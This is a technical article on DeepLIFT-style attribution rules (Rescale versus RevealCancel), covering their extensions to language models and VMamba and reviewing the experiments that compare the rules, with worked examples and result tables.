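DeltaTrace, by Liang and colleagues, extends DeepLIFT's approach to whole language models. It keeps fixed a response the model has already given and explains how the response's log-probability changes when certain words of the prompt are replaced by the model's end-of-sequence marker. The prompt with those replacements is the reference.

The backward pass applies the Rescale rule, which uses the slope Δy/Δx, at every activation function. It uses the equal split at products, including those in attention, and the softmax and normalisation rules above. The method needs two forward runs and one backward pass. It computes the attention terms in small blocks, so the extra memory grows linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically.

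The main test uses Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. A deletion test replaces the top-ranked words with the end-of-sequence marker, a few at a time, and measures how quickly the response becomes less probable. On a score called RISE, which summarises this curve, DeltaTrace was the best of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. On MAS, which also compares the size of the scores with the size of the drop, it was best on 11. These are RISE scores for five of the tasks, where lower is better and FlashTrace is the main competitor:

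| Task | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Combining several facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Retrieve 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Retrieve 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Retrieve 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace's three losses on RISE all came from tasks where the model has to retrieve several keys at once. With eight keys, two other methods also beat it. But DeltaTrace ranked first on those same tasks when methods were compared by how much of the known evidence they placed among their top 10% of words. With eight keys, it found 13.6% of the evidence and FlashTrace found 7.7%.

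The test masks words with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, which probably favours DeltaTrace. It also compares complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Rescale slopes or any other single rule. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by RISE and on 12 by MAS.

### MambaLIFT and interventions

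MambaLIFT's totals are also nearly exact inside the network. Kakati and Puhan checked 138 places in the smaller of their two VMamba models and found a worst relative error of about 2 parts in 10¹⁵. They then tested whether a mechanism's score predicts the effect of switching it off.

For each block of the network, one mechanism was reset to its reference value with everything else unchanged, and the drop in the logit was measured. The rank correlation between this drop and the mechanism's score was between 0.24 and 0.33 for the whole state-space branch, depending on the reference. It was slightly negative for both the memory and the selection mechanism, which sets how strongly each input enters the memory.

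The totals for memory across the whole network disagree as well:

| Reference | Share of the output change assigned to memory | Drop in the logit after switching memory off, relative to the output change |
|---|---|---|
| Four noise images | 30% | −29% |
| Uniform mean colour | 10% | −25% |
| Blurred copy of the image | 56% | 15% |

With noise references, MambaLIFT attributes almost a third of the output change to memory, but the logit rises when memory is removed (a negative drop).

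A bug is unlikely, because the scores and the measured drops agree to within about 0.1% when the reference is extremely close to the input. The scores divide joint effects among mechanisms, whereas switching off one mechanism removes every joint effect it takes part in. In the product example, the equal split gives each input a score of 2, but resetting either one to 0 lowers the output by 4. In VMamba, such joint effects are large enough to change signs and rankings. Kakati and Puhan conclude that their scores account for the output difference but do not estimate the effects of interventions.

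MambaLIFT did better on a test that removes pixels instead of mechanisms. The test measures how much more the logit falls when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first rather than the lowest-ranked ones. On 1,000 held-out images, the smaller model scored 4.16 with MambaLIFT, 3.88 with MambaLRP and 2.54 with Integrated Gradients using the same references. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP shrank when the replacement pixels came from a blurred copy of the image.

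Most of MambaLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients comes from its modified Linear rule at convolutions, not from the product rules or the Rescale slopes. The modified rule gives extra weight to terms that have the same sign as the unit's total change. On the images used for tuning, MambaLIFT scored 4.10 with the modified rule and 2.79 without it, while Integrated Gradients scored 2.52.

### Cancellation carries over

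DeltaTrace and MambaLIFT both keep Rescale's single slope at activation functions, so they should also fail as Rescale does when positive and negative terms cancel. This is an inference from their rules, not an experimental result.

Qwen3's feed-forward layers multiply a weighted sum u by SiLU(g), where g is another weighted sum. Suppose u is 1 on both the input and the reference, and g is 0 on the reference. On the input, one word adds 4 to g and another subtracts 7, so g is −3 and SiLU(g) is −0.14. SiLU's average slope between −3 and 0 is 0.047.

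| Word | Term in g | DeltaTrace score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.19 | 1.90 |
| Second | −7 | −0.33 | −2.04 |

Both words look unimportant under DeltaTrace, but masking only the second word would raise SiLU(g) from −0.14 to 3.93. The equal split at the product can't correct this, because the two words cancel inside g, before the multiplication.

RevealCancel would recover the Shapley values here, but DeltaTrace carries only one slope back through each activation function, and RevealCancel needs two.

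## What have experiments found?

The examples so far use networks small enough to work out by hand. They show what each rule does at a given unit, but not how often such units occur in trained networks. Only a few experiments, dating from 2017 to 2024, compare the two rules on trained networks, and they mostly use small networks and simple data. Some better-known studies of DeepLIFT tested only Rescale or don't state which rule they used.

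### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2017 on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly.

The test starts with an image of one digit, such as an 8, and tries to turn it into another, such as a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. Each pixel i gets one score for the original class and one for the target class, and the difference between them sets the order of erasure:

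$$S_i^{\text{diff}} = S_{i,\text{original}} - S_{i,\text{target}}.$$

The procedure erases pixels in order from the largest difference to the smallest. It erases at most 157 pixels (20% of the image), and only those with positive differences. A good ranking should place the strokes that make the digit an 8 rather than a 3 first. The result is the change in the log-odds between the two classes, which for a softmax classifier is the change in the gap between their logits.

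The test erases pixels by setting them to 0, which is also their value in the reference image. It therefore measures how well the scores identify the pixels that close the gap between the classes when reset to their reference values.

Across 1,000 images, RevealCancel beat gradient×input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. It was applied at every layer, according to the copy of the DeepLIFT package's README on GitLink. Shrikumar and colleagues found that using Rescale instead on various layers made the results worse. The main paper gives no figures for that swap and leaves the layer-by-layer comparison to an appendix.

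Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient×input. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation and thresholding are uncommon on this dataset. Since Rescale already fixes those two problems, RevealCancel's lead must have another source, presumably the way it handles terms that cancel. (They computed Integrated Gradients with only 5 or 10 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary, but the two settings gave similar results.)

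### What erasing pixels can prove

It is tempting to read the digit result as proof that RevealCancel handles joint dependencies better, as it does on the minimum of two inputs. The erasure test doesn't support that reading. Take two small networks with the input (5, 3, 1) and zeros as the reference:

$$A = \min(i_1,i_2)+i_3, \qquad B = \max(i_1,i_2)+i_3.$$

The minimum is i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), as before, and the maximum is i₁ + ReLU(i₂ − i₁). Erase the inputs in the order of their scores, skip those without a positive score, and see how fast the output falls:

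| Network | Rule | Scores | Output at the start | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (minimum) | Rescale | 0, 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A (minimum) | RevealCancel | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (maximum) | Rescale | 5, 0, 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B (maximum) | RevealCancel | 3.5, 1.5, 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Rescale does better than RevealCancel on the minimum, the function that motivated RevealCancel. Once either i₁ or i₂ has been erased, erasing the other has no effect, so the step spent erasing it under RevealCancel is wasted. On the maximum, RevealCancel does better because it gives credit to i₂, which determines the output once i₁ is erased. Rescale gives i₂ a score of 0, so i₂ is never erased.

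RevealCancel's scores are the exact Shapley values in both networks, so scores closer to the Shapley value don't consistently do better on the test either. RevealCancel's success on digits may mean that the network had many pixels that could substitute for each other. This is plausible for thick pen strokes, but the experiment can't confirm it.

The result also depends on how many pixels are erased. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time from an image of a zero, following the rankings of Integrated Gradients and of Occlusion-1, which scores each pixel by the drop in output when that pixel alone is set to 0. Occlusion-1 made the output fall faster over roughly the first 20 pixels, and Integrated Gradients did better after that. The better method would therefore differ between a test that stopped at 10 pixels and one that stopped at 157.

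Erasing pixels can also produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) notes that the model may not be reliable on such images. This is less of a worry for digits, where an erased stroke becomes background, than for photographs. One remedy, ROAR, trains a new model on images with the top-ranked pixels removed. But in the ROAR results that Sixt and colleagues cite, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally badly, and both did worse than a random ranking. The new model can also learn to use whatever pixels remain, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence about the model the scores were meant to explain.

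### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on one choice of how many features to remove. They defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every set S of n features, the scores in the set add up to the drop in output when those features become 0:

$$\sum_{i\in S} C_i = f(x) - f(x_{S\to 0}).$$

This property is the same as summation-to-delta when n is the total number of features and the reference is zero. Occlusion-1 satisfies it by construction when n is 1. No single set of scores can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly. For example, for min(i₁, i₂) at (5, 3), each input must score 3 when n is 1, but the two scores must add up to 3 when n is 2.

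Since exact agreement is impossible, they measured correlation. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and correlated each set's total score with the drop in output. They did this for n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The models included MNIST networks with four different activation functions, a small CIFAR-10 image classifier, the much larger Inception V3, and two classifiers of film reviews.

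Rescale and Integrated Gradients performed very similarly in most of these tests, particularly on the simple models. The clear exception was the LSTM, where the DeepLIFT implementation counted joint changes in the inputs to a product twice. On one of the review classifiers, a shallow network that behaved almost linearly, all the methods were equivalent. On Inception V3, every gradient-based method, including Rescale, poorly predicted whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

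These results support Rescale as a fast substitute for Integrated Gradients on networks without products, but the measure correlates each method's scores with the output, not with each other. Similar scores would be expected to produce similar curves, but different scores could also do so.

Ancona and colleagues state that they did not consider RevealCancel. Network A above gives an idea of how the test would have treated it:

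| Erased inputs | Drop in output | Sum of Rescale scores | Sum of RevealCancel scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| i₂ | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| i₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i₁, i₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| i₁, i₃ | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| i₂, i₃ | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

RevealCancel's correlation with the drops is 1 for single inputs and −1 for pairs, while Rescale's is 0.19 for single inputs and −0.19 for pairs. The effect is extreme because the example has only three inputs, whereas a real image has hundreds. Still, the example shows why a curve over many values of n is more informative than a single number, and why neither rule would necessarily score higher at every n.

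### Planted DNA motifs

In their other 2017 experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues knew where the evidence was because they inserted it into random DNA sequences of 200 letters. The evidence was up to three copies each of two motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained one network, with two convolutional layers, an averaging step and a dense layer, on three yes-or-no tasks, which were to detect whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1 and whether it contained TAL1.

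For each test sequence, "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" took the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each match. Because a sequence had at most three planted copies, at least two of the five were normally chance matches, which served as a control. A good method should give TAL1 a high score on the TAL1 task, a low score on the GATA1 task, and a high score on the joint task when both motifs are present. Stronger matches should also score higher than weak ones.

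They compared three versions of DeepLIFT:

| Activation rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Rescale everywhere | Occasionally missed TAL1 on the joint task |
| RevealCancel everywhere | Missed no strong TAL1 match on the joint task, but had more noise |
| Rescale on convolutional layers, RevealCancel on the dense layer | Found TAL1 on the joint task with less noise |

A miss here is a strong TAL1 match that got a total score of zero or less in a sequence with both motifs. Gradient×input and Integrated Gradients had such misses too. Guided Backpropagation (multiplied by the input) had none, but it credited TAL1 on the GATA1 task, where TAL1 is irrelevant. Gradient×input scores also jumped once a match reached a certain strength and differed little among stronger matches, which is a practical case of the thresholding problem.

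The RevealCancel scores for TAL1 motifs fell into tiers according to how many copies a sequence had, because RevealCancel divided the credit for TAL1's presence among the copies. A lower score for one copy therefore doesn't mean that it is a weaker binding site.

The mixed setting looked cleaner because RevealCancel alone picked up noise from inactive motif detectors. In a 2018 follow-up, Shrikumar and colleagues wrote that RevealCancel "comes with its own complexities" and that the mixed setting had been the default since version 0.6.6 of their package.

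Planting a motif shows where the evidence is in the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the network used it, because a network can reach a correct answer another way. This is much less of a problem in the joint task. A network that ignored TAL1 could not tell sequences with both motifs from those with only GATA1, so it could be right at most 75% of the time. If a network does much better than that, it must be using TAL1, and a method that gives TAL1 no attribution across many sequences has missed a motif the network relies on.

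The test can show that a motif got no credit, but it is weaker at checking how large a score should be, since scores of 0.3 and 0.5 both pass. The main paper also reports that the mixed setting reduced noise, but it supports this with scatter plots and an example sequence and doesn't quantify the reduction. The result comes from one simulated problem, in which the background letters were independent of each other, unlike those in a real genome.

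### Data with known effects

The most careful comparison of the two rules comes from Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They generated tables of data in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects, one per variable, plus random noise:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_p\,g(X_p) + \varepsilon.$$

The function g was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous for continuous variables, and the simulations also included binary and categorical variables. In the main test, four of the twelve variables had weak effects (β = 0.1), four had medium effects (0.4) and four had strong effects (1). The test used 200 trained dense ReLU networks with three hidden layers. Each variable's scores on 1,000 test cases were correlated with its true effects, β·g(X).

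Both rules identified the true effects well, as did Integrated Gradients. RevealCancel did particularly well, especially for binary and categorical variables, and so did the version that averages its scores over many references, which Koenen and Wright call DeepSHAP-RC. Weak effects were harder for every method to identify, at least partly because the networks learned them less well.

On the linear data, the networks explained 81% of the variance in Y, close to the roughly 82% that a perfect model would explain given these coefficients and noise of variance 1. On the piecewise linear and discontinuous data they explained 60%, while a plain linear model explained 38% and 20%, respectively. A mismatch between scores and true effects on those two datasets could come from the network as well as the rule.

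In these data, a binary variable's effect doesn't depend on the other variables. The effect has only two true values, so a perfect set of scores would also take only two. A lower correlation means that the variable's score changes when other variables do. RevealCancel's scores were evidently steadier than Rescale's. This fits the rules' behaviour at a single unit, where Rescale scores can change abruptly as the other terms switch the unit on or off. Koenen and Wright did not test this explanation.

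The design also makes the comparison unusually fair, because the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients agree on a sum of one-variable functions. People who prefer different principles for sharing an interaction would therefore agree on the right scores, and the differences between the rules here are mostly error. But such a sum has no interactions between variables, so the experiment doesn't test the cases where the two rules differ in principle. The variables were also statistically independent, so it doesn't test correlated columns, which can cancel and mislead RevealCancel.

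Doubling all of a variable's scores, or adding 5 to each, does not change their correlation with the correct values. Since the two rules often differ in the size of their scores, correlation can miss part of the difference between them.

Another simulation by Koenen and Wright asked a coarser question. Only 10 of 20 variables had any effect, and each method had to find them by ranking the variables by the magnitude of their scores. Here DeepSHAP-RC was among the most reliable methods and beat SHAP's general-purpose estimator. Methods with a single reference did markedly worse, a group that includes plain DeepLIFT. An important variable can get a score near zero just because its value on that case is close to the reference, and averaging over many references makes this less likely. Plain gradients, which were useless for estimating effects, did very well at this task. (In their discussion,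 Koenen and Wright credit "DeepLIFT-RC" with this result and list it among the Shapley-based methods, but the results section names DeepSHAP-RC.)

These simulations test the scores against effects in the data. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) instead compared both DeepLIFT rules with the network's own Shapley values on three datasets, estimating those values by sampling for MNIST and for DNA sequences. Its main aim was to demonstrate DASP, the less biased method described earlier, not to choose between the two rules. The comparison is useful for anyone who wants a fast estimate of Shapley values, but it can't show whether Shapley values are the right thing to estimate.

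### Do the scores depend on the later layers?

At a minimum, an explanation should change if the part of the network that makes the decision changes. Sixt and colleagues tested this in 2020 on a small CIFAR-10 network and two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images each. They covered gradient-based methods and many methods that modify the backward pass, including Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP.

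They ran three checks:

- They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The failing methods came out very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.
- They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. The maps of the failing methods stayed almost the same even after some convolutional layers had become random.
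- They started the backward pass from two random vectors and measured how closely the results pointed in the same direction. For the failing methods, the cosine similarity generally rose to at least 0.99 on the way back.

DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. (Sixt and colleagues count the LRP variant that equals gradient×input as a gradient method, and it passed as well.)

The cause of the failures is a fact about matrices. Methods that pass back only positive credit multiply by a matrix without negative entries at each layer, and repeated multiplication by such matrices pulls every starting vector towards the same direction. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and start from (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles:

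| Multiplications | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three steps, the result barely depends on the starting vector. In a network, the starting vector encodes the chosen class, so the map loses information about the class it should explain. If the first row is (2, −1) instead, the two vectors stay at right angles at every step. Negative entries preserve the information, although some matrices with negative entries preserve it less well.

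The matrices DeepLIFT multiplies have negative entries because its Linear rule mixes the positive and negative streams. When a weight is negative, a rise in the input contributes a negative term, so the multiplier for that rise comes from the negative side of the unit above. Sixt and colleagues tested a variant without this mixing, which used only positive weights for the positive stream and only negative weights for the negative stream. As their theory predicted, the variant lost its dependence on later layers, and it was among the fastest to do so. The negative stream also fails because multiplying two matrices with no positive entries gives a matrix with no negative entries.

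This doesn't count against RevealCancel. RevealCancel keeps separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts at each activation function, but the weighted sums still mix them.

Sixt and colleagues describe both rules but don't state which one they ran. Their equations keep separate positive and negative scores, which would be unnecessary under Rescale. They used the DeepLIFT package and another library, and if they kept the package's default at the time, they ran a mixture of the two rules. Their conclusion probably holds for Rescale too, because Rescale gives each unit a single multiplier. The backward pass then multiplies by the ordinary signed weights, as a gradient does, and gradients pass their test.

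A method can pass these checks and still give misleading scores. A plain gradient, for example, depends on the later layers but gives a score of 0 to both inputs of the saturating network. The checks can identify a method that ignores the decision, but they can't rank methods that respond to it.

### No comparison on large language models

No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to directly compare Rescale and RevealCancel on a large language model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding the parts of a language model that produce a given answer. Its table for attention heads and MLP blocks includes Integrated Gradients, input×gradient and a form of LRP for attention, but neither DeepLIFT rule. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) discusses DeepLIFT, but covers both rules with one proposition about their reliability. DeltaTrace and MambaLIFT,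 the recent extensions of DeepLIFT to large models, use the Rescale slope at activation functions, and their papers report no runs with RevealCancel.

The digit network and the DNA network from 2017 had two convolutional layers each, and the tabular networks of 2024 had three hidden layers. None of them contained attention, gates or layer normalisation. In a language model, how the attribution method handles those parts could easily matter more than the choice of activation rule, so a ranking from these small networks may not hold there.

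A useful test would change only the rule at the activation functions and keep the model, the reference and the rules for products and normalisation fixed. Kakati and Puhan replaced other rules one at a time in this way. RevealCancel would be harder to include because current PyTorch libraries don't offer it. The test would also need a measure that separates the rules. In the previous section's SiLU example, masking the two words one at a time would distinguish the rules, but masking both together would not, because the two words' attributions have the same sum under both rules.
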